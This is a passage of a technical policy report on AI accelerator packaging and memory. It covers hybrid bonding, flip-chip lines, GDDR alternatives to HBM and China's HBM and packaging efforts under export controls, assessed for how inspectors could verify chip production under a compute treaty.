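Li and colleagues' most important claim for manufacturing is that a mature process can already stack four DRAM layers, for a total of at least 80 gigabytes. They attribute this to their "industry collaborators" and give no yield. The capacity is plausible, since at the density of SK hynix's HBM3, four layers holding 80 gigabytes would cover about 1,000 square millimetres of processor. That is too large for one lithography exposure, so the design would need either denser DRAM or more than one processor die.

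Some published proposals are more modest. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure* describes one that puts two DRAM dies on a 28-nanometre processor, following an earlier design at 40 nanometres. Many more fabs could make chips like these, but the chips would do far less computing than an H100.

The evidence is stronger that Chinese companies can do the bonding itself. YMTC, a flash-memory maker, already makes memory cells and control circuits on separate wafers and bonds them together in volume, so its engineers know how to polish, clean and align wafers for bonding. However, flash runs much cooler than an AI processor, and a stack of several DRAM layers needs more bonds than YMTC's basic two-wafer design. YMTC's experience would shorten the development of an accelerator with bonded memory, but it doesn't prove that a Chinese company could build a good one.

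### The verdict on bonded memory

Hybrid bonding avoids the present watch list, but it requires another specialised machine, the hybrid bonder. Inspectors could add hybrid bonders to the list, both those that join whole wafers and those that place single dies. The US rule of December 2024 left these machines out, so export records would be a poor starting point for a register of them.

As with TC bonders, the register would have to be almost complete, because two unregistered machines could do the bonding for 100,000 accelerators in a year. At the 39 percent yield calculated above, 1,000 bonded accelerators would take about 40 processor wafers and 160 DRAM wafers, with four bonds per stack. At one bond an hour, a deliberately slow assumption, one machine could make all 160 bonds in a week.

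Makers of flash memory and camera sensors also use hybrid bonders, so finding one would not by itself be suspicious. Inspectors would need to know which wafers went into it. DRAM wafers arriving at a site that also receives advanced processor wafers would be a much better sign of AI accelerator production than the bonder alone.

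## Ordinary flip-chip assembly lines

The simplest substitute route needs no unusual packaging. A plant mounts a processor die by itself on a package substrate, and a board maker solders ordinary memory chips around the finished package. Phones, PCs and cars all contain chips mounted this way, so hundreds of sites have suitable machines. The memory is slower than HBM, but this matters much less for some kinds of AI work than for others.

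### Inside a flip-chip line

Work starts with a wafer that already has solder bumps. A saw cuts the wafer into dies. A placement machine picks up each die, turns it face down, dips the bumps in flux and sets the die on its substrate. Dozens or even thousands of packages then go through an oven together, where the solder melts and joins each die to its substrate. Next the plant washes off the flux residue and runs liquid resin, called underfill, into the gap beneath the die. The resin hardens and reduces the strain on the joints. After adding a lid and the outer solder balls, the plant tests the package.

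The placement machine is the main expense. In 2022 Patel put the price of an advanced one at about $450,000 and its output at 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour. A TC bonder cost about $1.25 million and placed 500 to 1,000 dies an hour. The ovens are cheap, and one oven can handle the output of several placement machines.

TC bonders spend most of their time heating and cooling. These steps take up 71 percent of one bonding cycle in *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), a set of slides by the equipment maker Kulicke & Soffa.

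A flip-chip machine is also easy to house. *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advX*, from the Dutch company Besi, describes one that weighs 2.1 tonnes and covers less than two square metres of floor.

### How many lines exist

The industry association SEMI keeps the most complete list of packaging plants. SEMI (2026) counts more than 820 assembly and test facilities worldwide, up from 750 a year earlier. SEMI's *Worldwide Assembly & Test Facility Database* (2026) gives a partial breakdown by region:

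| Region | Sites owned by OSATs | Sites owned by chipmakers |
|---|---|---|
| China | More than 150 | About 45 |
| Taiwan | More than 130 | Not given |
| Southeast Asia | More than 60 | More than 50 |
| Americas | Not given | Nearly 20 |

These regional figures are probably too low. They match those in SEMI's *New edition of database tracks 33% more facilities and highlights advanced packaging* (2024), even though SEMI has since added more than 150 facilities to the list. SEMI says the largest additions in 2026 were in China and Taiwan.

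Many of these plants do not do flip-chip work. The 2024 edition found that more than 30 percent of sites offered some kind of advanced packaging, which SEMI defines to include flip-chip assembly, fan-out and stacked packages. If that share still holds, about 250 of today's sites offer it. The same edition lists more than 85 plants that put bumps on wafers, so probably between 85 and 250 sites have flip-chip lines.

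Nobody seems to publish a count of flip-chip machines, but sales allow a rough estimate. Market figures in Besi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) imply that the industry spent about $780 million on die-attach machines in 2025, including hybrid bonders and simpler machines as well as flip-chip ones, but excluding TC bonders. If flip-chip machines made up a quarter to a half of that spending and sold for $450,000 each, makers sold 430 to 870 of them that year. Ten years of sales at that rate would give a fleet of 4,300 to 8,700.

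An estimate based on output is lower. TechInsights' *Why the Advanced Packaging Semiconductor Market No Longer Moves as One* forecasts 115 billion logic packages for 2026. A machine that places 5,000 dies an hour for 6,000 hours a year handles 30 million, so fewer than 4,000 machines could place one die in every package. Many of those packages use wires instead of bumps, which would lower the estimate further, but others contain several dies and some machines stand idle, which would raise it. "A few thousand" machines is about as precise as the evidence allows, and even that could be wrong by a factor of three.

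The fleet of TC bonders is smaller. ASMPT (2025) claims the world's largest installed base, at more than 500. This figure may include many of the nearly 300 that Intel owned in 2022, so adding the two could count some machines twice. ASMPT's figure certainly leaves out much of the memory industry, because Hanmi has 71.2 percent of the market for HBM bonders, according to a TechInsights estimate in 아시아경제's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 '2.5D TC 본더' 첫 공개* (2026). A total of 1,000 to 2,000 seems reasonable.

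Three thousand flip-chip machines, each placing 5,000 dies an hour, could place about 13 times as many dies as 1,500 TC bonders, each placing 750. The gap in machine numbers may narrow, since DQ India's *Advanced packaging fuels transformation in back-end equipment* cites a forecast that TC bonder sales will grow 11.6 percent a year to 2030, compared with about 5 percent for flip-chip bonders.

Inspectors could probably count the better flip-chip machines. Besi had 82 percent of the 2024 market for machines that place dies to within 7 micrometres, again excluding TC bonders, so its delivery records would cover most recent sales. Its customers include Intel, Texas Instruments, the Taiwanese packager ASE, and the Chinese packagers JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. The list will grow, as Besi's report shows 28 packaging plants planned worldwide, including seven in China and six in the United States.

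### What an oven can and cannot join

Flip-chip lines are limited mainly by contact spacing, die size, warpage and placement accuracy. None of these limits rules out a large single-die AI processor.

Besi lists its machine's accuracy as 4 micrometres, about half as precise as a TC bonder. An error of that size hardly matters when contacts are 100 to 130 micrometres apart, as they are on many ordinary packages. Even at 130 micrometres, an 800-square-millimetre processor has room for about 47,000 contacts. A 4-micrometre error would take up much more of the margin at the 25-micrometre spacing that Intel is developing for EMIB-T.

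The machine accepts dies up to 40 millimetres long. A lithography scanner cannot print a die longer than about 33 millimetres in one exposure, so any ordinary processor die fits, but a finished module on one of the largest silicon interposers is too large. The machine also needs dies at least 50 micrometres thick, which excludes the 30-micrometre dies in the tallest HBM stacks.

Makers of larger packages are moving towards TC bonders. ASMPT's engineers wrote in Chip Scale Review in 2023 that mass reflow "becomes impossible" for joined dies larger than six exposure fields, or about 5,000 square millimetres, on substrates at least twice that size. ASMPT sells TC bonders, but its customers seem to agree. A packager ordered 19 of them in December 2025, and ASMPT (2026) announced orders for more than 50 others the following July, all for mounting large groups of joined dies on substrates.

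The uses of flip-chip and TC bonders overlap, however. *한미반도체, HBM TC본더 넘어 2.5D 패키징 공략 본격화* (조, 2026) reports that Hanmi sells both for AI packages and lets customers choose between them. Foundries and packagers already use two of its flip-chip models in mass production. An analyst therefore can't assume that a line without TC bonders makes only simple packages.

The mismatch in expansion that warps a package in the oven keeps straining its joints for years afterwards. If an organic substrate expands by 15 parts per million per degree and a processor 28 millimetres square warms by 60°C, the substrate under its corners would move about 15 micrometres farther than the silicon if unconstrained. Underfill spreads this strain over the whole die, but a badly formed joint can still crack after enough heating and cooling.

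AMD's Fiji, an early graphics processor with HBM on a silicon interposer, had this problem. Patel says the assembly process left imperfect bonds, and that repeated heating and cooling eventually made many of the products fail. He calls the failure rate "quite high" but gives no number. TSMC and ASE later improved their processes, though in 2022 he still considered such failures fairly common where temperatures swing widely. Accelerators in a data centre that runs day and night would go through fewer temperature swings than a graphics card in a gaming PC. A state could also accept some failures after a year or two if it needed the machines for only one training run.

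Intel used TC bonders even on ordinary packages to avoid such losses. A TC bonder can press on the die and vibrate it to break up oxide on the metal, and it can also handle bridge and stacked packages. The extra cost is tiny for an expensive chip. Over five years at 6,000 hours a year, a $1.25 million bonder that places 750 dies an hour costs less than 6 cents per die, compared with about 0.3 cents for a $450,000 flip-chip machine that places 5,000. In its slides, Kulicke & Soffa estimates that a TC bonder adds only about 0.2 percent to the cost of a package.

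### Accelerators with ordinary memory

Two kinds of DRAM can sit outside the processor's package. GDDR is fast memory for graphics cards, and LPDDR is low-power memory for phones and laptops. Both come as small finished packages that a board maker solders onto the board like any other part.

Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a 2025 professional graphics card that also runs AI models, has a single processor die and 96 gigabytes of GDDR7 memory. Its 512 data lines to memory each carry 28 gigabits a second, for a total of 1.8 terabytes a second. GDDR has fewer lines than the memory on the H100, but makes up for much of the difference by running each one faster. The H100 has 5,120 lines, each carrying only about 5.2 gigabits a second.

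Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra, a card for running trained models, uses LPDDR memory. The card's memory holds more data than that of either Nvidia product but delivers it much more slowly. The figures below are for the whole card, which has four processors.

Groq's first-generation chip has no external memory. Like a wafer-scale chip, it keeps its data in SRAM among the computing circuits, but it is an ordinary die and holds only 230 megabytes. Groq had it made with a 14-nanometre process, which is much older than those used for other leading AI processors. A state that built such chips would not need DRAM for them.

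The specifications in the table are the manufacturers' own, except for the speed of the RTX PRO 6000. Nvidia advertises 4,000 trillion operations a second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. The speed for 16-bit numbers without sparsity is about 500 trillion operations a second.

| | H100 | RTX PRO 6000 | Cloud AI 100 Ultra | Groq chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | HBM | GDDR | LPDDR | SRAM |
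| 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | 989 | 500 | 288 | 188 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB | 128 GB | 0.23 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.3 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 0.55 TB/s | 80 TB/s |
| Devices needed to hold a 70-billion-parameter model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 305 |
| Most tokens a second for one conversation | 47 | 26 | 8 | 1,140 |

### How bandwidth limits text generation

The last two rows are calculations for a model such as Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each. To produce one token, the accelerator has to read every weight from memory once. If the memory delivers *B* bytes a second and the model has *P* parameters of *b* bytes each, one conversation can receive at most

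*B* / (*P·b*)

tokens a second. For the H100, that is 3.3 trillion divided by 70 billion, or 47. Real systems are slower, because they also have to read the earlier part of the conversation and wait for other steps to finish.

The Groq figure assumes that 305 chips each hold a piece of the model and work in turn. Each chip reads its own piece very quickly, but every token has to pass through all 305 chips. Several chips could work on the same piece at once to go faster, but they would have to exchange more data.

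A company that serves many users can get around much of this limit by processing their conversations together. The accelerator reads each weight once and uses it for every conversation in the group, so total output rises with group size until the processor can't calculate any faster. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion here, which limits the H100 to about 7,100 tokens a second and the RTX PRO 6000 to about 3,600. Each would need to handle roughly 140 to 150 conversations at once to reach those speeds.

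In practice, a single device would run out of memory first. Each token of conversation takes about a third of a megabyte in this model. With the weights loaded, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for about 30,000 tokens across all its conversations. The RTX PRO 6000 has 26 gigabytes left, enough for nearly 80,000. So although the GDDR card is slower for a single user, it can keep more conversations going at once.

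### Why training suffers less

A training run uses each weight on many tokens at once, so memory bandwidth matters only relative to how much computing the processor can do. The RTX PRO 6000 has roughly half the H100's computing speed and half its memory bandwidth, so the ratio is similar. It can do about 280 operations for each byte its memory delivers, and the H100 can do about 300.

The Cloud AI 100 Ultra is less balanced, with about 520 operations per byte, so programmers would have to reuse each number more often to keep it busy. Qualcomm also designed it to run trained models rather than train them.

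Training needs much more memory than generating text because the system has to store the corrections to the weights and running averages of past corrections, as well as the weights themselves. A common rule is 16 bytes per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 14 H100s or 12 RTX PRO 6000s, but almost 4,900 Groq chips. Small SRAM chips are therefore a very poor choice for training, although they are excellent for generating text quickly.

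GDDR cards are also slower at exchanging data with each other. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, counting both directions. The RTX PRO 6000 lacks such a link and relies on its ordinary connection to the server, which carries about 128 gigabytes a second. Methods that split each calculation among several chips would run badly on it, so programmers would have to give each card its own layers of the model instead.

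An example suggests that they could make this work. Suppose a state has 2,000 of these cards and divides them into groups of 16, each holding one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model. Each card then holds about 70 gigabytes of training data and has 26 gigabytes to spare. If every step covers 4 million tokens and the cards run at 40 percent of their peak speed, the calculations take 4.2 seconds. Each card must then send about 17.5 gigabytes so that the groups can combine their corrections. At 50 gigabytes a second, that takes 0.35 seconds and makes the step about 8 percent longer. Passing data between layers and waiting for slow cards would add more time.

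At 40 percent of peak speed, those 2,000 cards would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. A thousand H100s would take as long at the same efficiency; the earlier figure of twelve days assumes they run at peak speed. On this estimate, a state that gives up HBM needs roughly twice as many accelerators for training and has a harder time programming them, but it could still carry out a forbidden training run.

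### What a count of machines would reveal

An inspector who knew the location of every flip-chip machine in the world would still learn almost nothing about accelerator production, because accelerators need so little machine time. At 3,000 dies an hour, one machine could place the processors for 2,000 GDDR cards in 40 minutes. Placing the 200,000 processors needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents would take it less than three days. A plant could fit this work between orders for car or phone chips without buying new machines.

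The machines' uses are a little less mixed than they used to be. About half of Besi's 2025 orders were for AI, including hybrid bonders and machines for optical links. But Besi sells mainly to the advanced end of the market, and in the forecast relayed by DQ India, growth in flip-chip bonders comes from cars, consumer goods and industry. TechInsights notes that processors make up only a small share of all logic packages.

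Even the finished product can be hard to classify as a gaming card or an accelerator. Nvidia uses the same processor die design in the RTX PRO 6000 and the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card with the same memory bandwidth and a third of the memory capacity. A line that packages processors for gaming cards already carries out most of the steps needed to make accelerators.

SEMI's list of plants would be a better starting point than a register of machines. SEMI says more than 170 of the 820 facilities name AI or high-performance computing among their markets. Inspectors could begin with those sites and look for dies of around 750 square millimetres, which are far larger than most chips for phones or cars. The list would help them find declared plants with the right experience, but it would not include an undeclared line.

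## China's packaging and HBM effort under export controls

China is the only country that has tried to replace foreign HBM on an industrial scale. Since December 2024, US rules have barred Samsung, SK hynix and Micron from selling HBM there, and Chinese companies have been learning to stack their own memory and package it with their own processors.

Under these controls, Chinese companies could still buy many foreign machines, had months to build up stocks before the HBM rule took effect, and faced no plant inspections. Production was therefore easier for them than it would be for a state under treaty inspection. They also had little reason to try cruder methods, such as stacking four memory dies with an ordinary flip-chip bonder, so China's record is weak evidence about whether those methods work.

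The controls also restrict memory more than packaging. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory Is Key to China's AI Ambition*, written while the US government was still considering the HBM rule, noted that sanctions did not directly target advanced packaging. If memory has since become a tighter limit for China than packaging, the stricter controls may be one reason.

### CXMT's yields

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker, with about 10 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, Zakaria (2025) wrote that reaching HBM3E or HBM4 would be a tremendous achievement for China and expected a lack of advanced equipment to hold the country back. Within a year, CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers.

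In an October 2026 Reuters story carried by The Standard, two unnamed people familiar with the plans put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. CXMT still expected to start limited production by the end of the year. One of the two said that the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT has sent out a standard version and another with changes meant to improve yield. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, the companies testing the memory include Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Cambricon, and they could use it in products in 2027.

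The lower speed is only a small handicap. At 6.4 gigabits a second per line, an HBM3 stack supplies about 0.8 terabytes a second, so four stacks would match the bandwidth in the H100 example.

The yield is harder to interpret because Reuters defines it as the share of chips coming off the line that meet specifications, without listing the steps it covers. *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), a Russian article relaying South Korea's Chosun, gives a breakdown for CXMT's older 8-layer HBM3. At first 25 to 30 percent of the stacks work, and about 70 percent of those pass final testing, for an overall yield of 18 to 21 percent. Stacking and the TSVs, of which each chip may have around 3,000, cause more trouble than the DRAM dies.

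SK hynix's figures may cover more of the process than CXMT's. In *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다*, 조 reports a cumulative HBM4 yield in the mid-60% range, counting all losses from the DRAM wafer to the final test. If CXMT's figure leaves out faulty DRAM dies, the gap between the companies is wider than the reported yields suggest.

| Product | Reported yield | Steps covered | Stacks started per good one (calculated) |
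|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT HBM3, 8 layers | 25–30% | Before final testing | 3.3–4.0 |
| CXMT HBM3, 8 layers | 18–21% | After final testing | 4.8–5.6 |
| CXMT HBM3E | 20–30% | Not stated | 3.3–5.0 |
| SK hynix, in Reuters' comparison | About 70% | Not stated | 1.4 |
| SK hynix HBM4 | Mid-60s | DRAM wafer to final test | 1.5 |

Based on Reuters' figures, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK hynix to get the same number of good ones. That makes the memory expensive, and one of Reuters' sources expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents.

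CXMT's results also show that the worked example of 1,000 accelerators was too optimistic in assuming that a newcomer would stack 95 percent of layers successfully. If all of CXMT's HBM3 losses before final testing came from stacking, its success rate would be 84 to 86 percent per layer.

Even at yields this low, a state could make enough HBM for a thousand accelerators. The newcomer needed about 11,200 good stacks, which would take 300,000 to 450,000 DRAM dies at 8 layers per stack and a yield of 20 to 30 percent. A wafer has room for about 600 dies the size of SK hynix's HBM3, so those dies would take 500 to 750 wafers if every die were good. CXMT's three fabs can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. Memory for 100,000 accelerators would take at most a quarter of their combined capacity for one month.

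### How CXMT stacks its memory, and why it makes so little

ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reports that CXMT chose MR-MUF for HBM3, so it is not using the reference route. The article describes a tacking step, which supports the inference from SK hynix's purchases of TC bonders that MR-MUF includes one. CXMT has therefore replaced the film in TC-NCF but probably still needs TC bonders.

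CXMT's HBM3 schedule has slipped repeatedly. The company aimed to start mass production in the first half of 2026, but ZDNet Korea found in April that it was still ordering only sample quantities of materials and parts. Mujtaba reported a delay to the second half of the year in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Digital Today relays a plan to devote 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, a fifth of CXMT's capacity. Even at a 20 percent yield, that would be enough for more than 100,000 eight-stack accelerators a month, so the plan is better read as an ambition for now.

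Press reports have often described Chinese HBM production as further along than it was. In 2025, TrendForce relayed a claim that CXMT had started mass-producing HBM2 in late 2024. In February 2026, AI Frontiers estimated that China would produce about 7 million HBM dies that year, enough for about 600,000 accelerators. The accelerator figure works only if "dies" means complete stacks. But in November, Tom's Hardware found that no Chinese manufacturer could make HBM in volume, so the AI Frontiers estimate now looks far too high.

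The low output may have commercial as well as technical causes. HBM3 dies are three to four times as large as ordinary DRAM dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (2026), so each wafer yields far fewer of them. CXMT earned a gross margin of almost 85 percent on its main business in the first half of 2026, and TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026) cites a report that customers have booked its capacity through 2027. CXMT could use the wafers it puts into a failing HBM line to make other DRAM and sell it at a large profit.

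CXMT has set aside 9 billion of the 29.5 billion yuan from its share sale for advanced DRAM research, with HBM and its packaging among the priorities. A government determined to have accelerators could also order the company to give up some of its ordinary business, so CXMT's output is not necessarily the most that China could make.

### The other HBM projects

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI accelerators, already sells the Atlas 350, an accelerator card with HBM that it calls its own. The card launched in March 2026 with Huawei's Ascend 950PR processor and 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei has not said who makes the memory. AI Frontiers had suggested CXMT, or Huawei itself with partners.

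Tom's Hardware covers two smaller DRAM companies with ties to Huawei, and neither looks like a strong candidate to supply its HBM. SwaySure, which Huawei reportedly backs, is still building a 28-nanometre line that the memory analyst Jim Handy doubts could make HBM. Fujian Jinhua sells Huawei about 90 percent of its output, but it makes DDR4, an older kind of ordinary DRAM. Under a treaty, inspectors could not complete a material balance for the Atlas 350 until Huawei named the supplier of its HBM.

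XMC, a contract chipmaker in Wuhan, plans to join HBM dies by another method, hybrid bonding, using technology from YMTC, which controlled XMC until July 2026. XMC has been building an HBM line with a capacity of 3,000 wafers a month since February 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production. It doesn't make HBM's DRAM dies, so it would have to get them from a company such as CXMT. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production* described a possible partnership of this kind in September 2025, pairing YMTC's experience in bonding with CXMT's in DRAM.

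CXMT's own stacking capacity may depend on a new plant in Shanghai. In June 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker gets $2.4 billion to build HBM for AI processors* reported that CXMT's parent company, Innotron, would open the plant by mid-2026 and package 30,000 "units" a month there. The plant is now due at the end of 2026 with the same capacity, and will cost at least $2.5 billion.

The plant's possible output varies widely depending on what "units" means. If a unit is one stack, the plant could supply at most 3,750 eight-stack accelerators a month. If a unit is a DRAM wafer with 600 dies, it could start 2.25 million 8-layer stacks a month, enough for 56,000 to 84,000 such accelerators a month at CXMT's reported yields.

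The cost suggests that the figure counts wafers, not single stacks. If it counted stacks, $2.4 billion spread over five years of output would come to more than $1,300 a stack, whereas Epoch AI estimates that all the memory in a B200 costs about $2,900. An inspector should still confirm the unit before using the figure.

Some Chinese designers avoid HBM altogether. According to Tom's Hardware, Axera's AX8860P runs trained models with LPDDR5X memory instead, but accelerators used for training, such as Huawei's, still need HBM.

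### Stocks bought before the controls

Foreign memory has mattered more to Chinese accelerators than any of these projects. US officials signalled for nine months that HBM controls were coming, then left about a month between announcing the rule and applying it. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and the internet company Baidu stockpiled 6 million Samsung stacks before the announcement. Huawei and other Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month before the rule took effect.

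Thirteen million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight each. AI Frontiers considers the 910C's memory bandwidth comparable to an H100's. About a sixteenth of the stock would therefore be enough for 100,000 H100-equivalents, the upper end of the range that would matter under a treaty, and monitoring TC bonders would not detect accelerators built from it. Treaty negotiations would probably last longer than nine months, so a state would have at least that much warning.

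HBM continued to reach China after the rule took effect, because the controls did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung stacks loosely to very simple chips so that buyers in China could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis thinks this trade has stopped, because the companies' revenues have returned to normal. Reuters' sources say Chinese chipmakers now look for HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the usual price.

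By autumn 2026 the memory shortage was affecting prices. Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs complicated their plans to expand production.

### How the Ascend 910C is put together

Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two processor dies in one package. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had taken one apart. It had analysed the packaging of the chip's predecessor, the 910B, in 2024. Strom reports in *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C* that TechInsights found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix. Notebookcheck specifies that the processor dies came from TSMC, which Huawei had gained access to despite the export restrictions, and that the HBM was of an older generation. TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had examined in October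 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling it.

The public description of how the dies are joined comes from Lennart Heim, an AI hardware analyst, whose account TrendForce cites via Wccftech. Each die sits on its own silicon interposer, and the two interposers connect through the organic substrate beneath them. Signals between a die and its neighbouring memory therefore travel over fine silicon wiring, while signals between the two dies pass through the substrate's coarser wiring.

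Amazon's Trainium packages have a layout similar to that of Huawei's 910C, but with organic interposers. Both companies benefit from using smaller interposers, which have better yields. If each half of a 910C had the largest die a scanner can print and four HBM stacks of about 100 square millimetres each, it would need an interposer of roughly 1,250 square millimetres, half the size of the largest CoWoS-S interposers.

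The design also resembles Huawei's older packages. Tom's Hardware describes the original Ascend 910 as having a processor die, an input-output die, four HBM2E stacks and two dummy dies that kept the layout uniform. Doubling a layout like this would have been much easier than developing one large interposer for both halves.

Huawei's approach makes the link between the dies slower. BestHub's *Inside Huawei’s Ascend 910C AI Chip*, a secondhand summary of Heim's analysis, estimates that the link has a tenth to a twentieth of the bandwidth that Nvidia's CoWoS packages provide. It gives no measurement, so the figure is a rough guide at best. As with GDDR cards, programmers could work around a slow link by giving each die its own part of the model.

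Huawei obtained the processors and the memory separately, so someone had to join them afterwards, most likely in China. Notebookcheck relays an estimate of 653,000 units of the 910C with TSMC dies. At eight HBM stacks each, they would use 5.2 million stacks, about 40 percent of the reported stock. If the estimate is roughly right, China's packagers can join HBM to hundreds of thousands of processors. But they use silicon interposers, so the 910C is not an example of a state avoiding the reference route. An interposer line that produced it would be a tracked facility under the packaging watch list.

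### What the packagers can do

JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and SJ Semiconductor are the Chinese packaging companies mentioned most often in reports about HBM. Tom's Hardware wrote in 2024 that all three already had the technology to combine HBM with processors, but it gave no production volumes or equipment suppliers. The table compares their reported capabilities with the 910C.

| Product or company | Packaging method | Evidence of production |
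|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Ascend 910C | Two silicon interposers on an organic substrate | An estimate of 653,000 units |
| JCET | XDFOI, a dense fan-out package designed for HBM | Reportedly shown in 2024, with no output figure |
| Tongfu | Packages with several small processor dies; reported HBM2 samples | Its filings mention DRAM and flash packaging but no HBM |
| SJ Semiconductor | Unspecified method of integrating HBM | No output figure |

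JCET's XDFOI is the closest of these to a true substitute because it replaces the silicon interposer with fan-out wiring. However, showing a package at a trade event does not demonstrate that it is being produced. On this evidence, China has used only silicon interposers, and not fan-out or bridges, to join HBM to processors in volume.

Several Chinese fabs should be able to make a silicon interposer. Tom's Hardware suggests a process of about the 65-nanometre class for this, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes processors at 7 nanometres. TSV etching and bonding are more likely to require foreign machines.

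### Whose machines they use

Chinese chip factories still buy most of their equipment abroad. A Chinese research firm estimates that domestic tools make up 23 percent of new purchases by value and 35 percent of installations (cited in 이, 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*). These figures cover chip factories in general, so the shares in HBM packaging could be higher or lower.

CXMT relies on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands and on other equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. AI Frontiers cites an analysis concluding that CXMT has probably stockpiled enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. After that, it expects CXMT to have trouble expanding production or moving to more advanced memory.

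TC bonders come mainly from South Korea. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) cited a report that Chinese orders were rising as the country expanded HBM2 production. A month later, TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) cited a rumour that Hanmi had told its Chinese customers it would stop shipping the machines. The Chinese outlet behind the rumour expected that a halt would slow the growth of HBM capacity and raise wafer costs by almost 30 percent.

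Hanmi stayed in the Chinese market. In March 2026 it sponsored the SEMICON China trade show in Shanghai, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026). It displayed new TC bonders there for mounting processors and HBM on silicon interposers. ZDNet Korea's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 2.5D TC 본더 첫 전시* reports that Chinese and Taiwanese foundries had recently asked for these machines and that Hanmi was about to supply them. Hanmi may still have stopped selling China its memory-stacking bonders, but it was openly offering bonders for the next packaging step.

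Nobody has published a count of the TC bonders in China. TrendForce relays that South Korea exported $1.4 billion of chipmaking equipment to China in 2024, 42 percent more than the year before, and that about half went to Chinese memory companies. If TC bonders at $1.2 million each made up 5 percent of that half, Chinese memory makers would have bought about 30 of them that year. At CXMT's reported yields, four to six bonders, each handling 1,000 dies an hour, could stack the memory for 100,000 accelerators in a year. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to find such machines years after their sale.

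Chinese toolmakers are trying to replace imported tools. Naura, which has 30 percent of China's market for etching tools, now offers machines for etching TSVs, depositing the films that line them and cleaning the wafers. Maxwell has reportedly developed a hybrid bonder for HBM. 박 (2026) adds in *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* that Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing are extending their existing technologies to hybrid bonding, dicing and wafer thinning.

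Tom's Hardware found no indication of how ready the HBM tools were for mass production, and warned that yield would probably improve more slowly on a line full of new local machines. The one Chinese TC bonder in these reports comes from PrecisioNext. According to TrendForce, it supports only a limited range of processes, such as TC-NCF, whereas CXMT chose MR-MUF.

### The AMD licence

A packager can acquire some of what it needs without importing it, for example by buying existing plants. In 2016 the US processor designer AMD sold an 85 percent stake in its two packaging plants, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu for about $371 million. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) reports that a Chinese state investment fund provided about three-quarters of the money. The US committee that screens foreign investments did not review the sale,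 because packaging then looked like a routine, mature business.

AMD's deal with Tongfu included a permanent, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to use AMD's packaging technology at the two plants. The licence covers work for any customer and would continue even if AMD sold its remaining 15 percent stake. The US introduced packaging controls nine years later, but they govern shipments of goods and cannot undo the technology transfer. Sanctions on Tongfu would also hurt AMD, which bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025.

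It is unclear how much this helped China's accelerators. In a filing, Tongfu named Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, as an important customer in a passage about the former AMD plants. Wilcox found no public record that Tongfu had used the licensed technology for customers other than AMD, and Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Ascend chips. The licence covers basic processes that more advanced packaging builds on. AMD itself uses TSMC to package its MI300X, an accelerator with HBM.

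The case shows a limit of tracking tools under a treaty. Inspectors could register every TC bonder at Suzhou and Penang without learning whether the engineers there could run a similar line elsewhere. CXMT also relied on experience from abroad. Its founder studied and worked in the United States before returning to China, and SemiAnalysis attributes the company's rise partly to technology transfer and the movement of skilled people. A state still needs the machines, but know-how shortens the time it takes to put them to use.

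### Was packaging really substituted?

China may have solved packaging quickly and then run short of memory. The 910C's reported output, memory prices, and CXMT's decision to start production while discarding most of its stacks all support this reading. Reuters' sources say CXMT is going ahead because Chinese accelerator makers cannot get enough advanced memory to raise their output.

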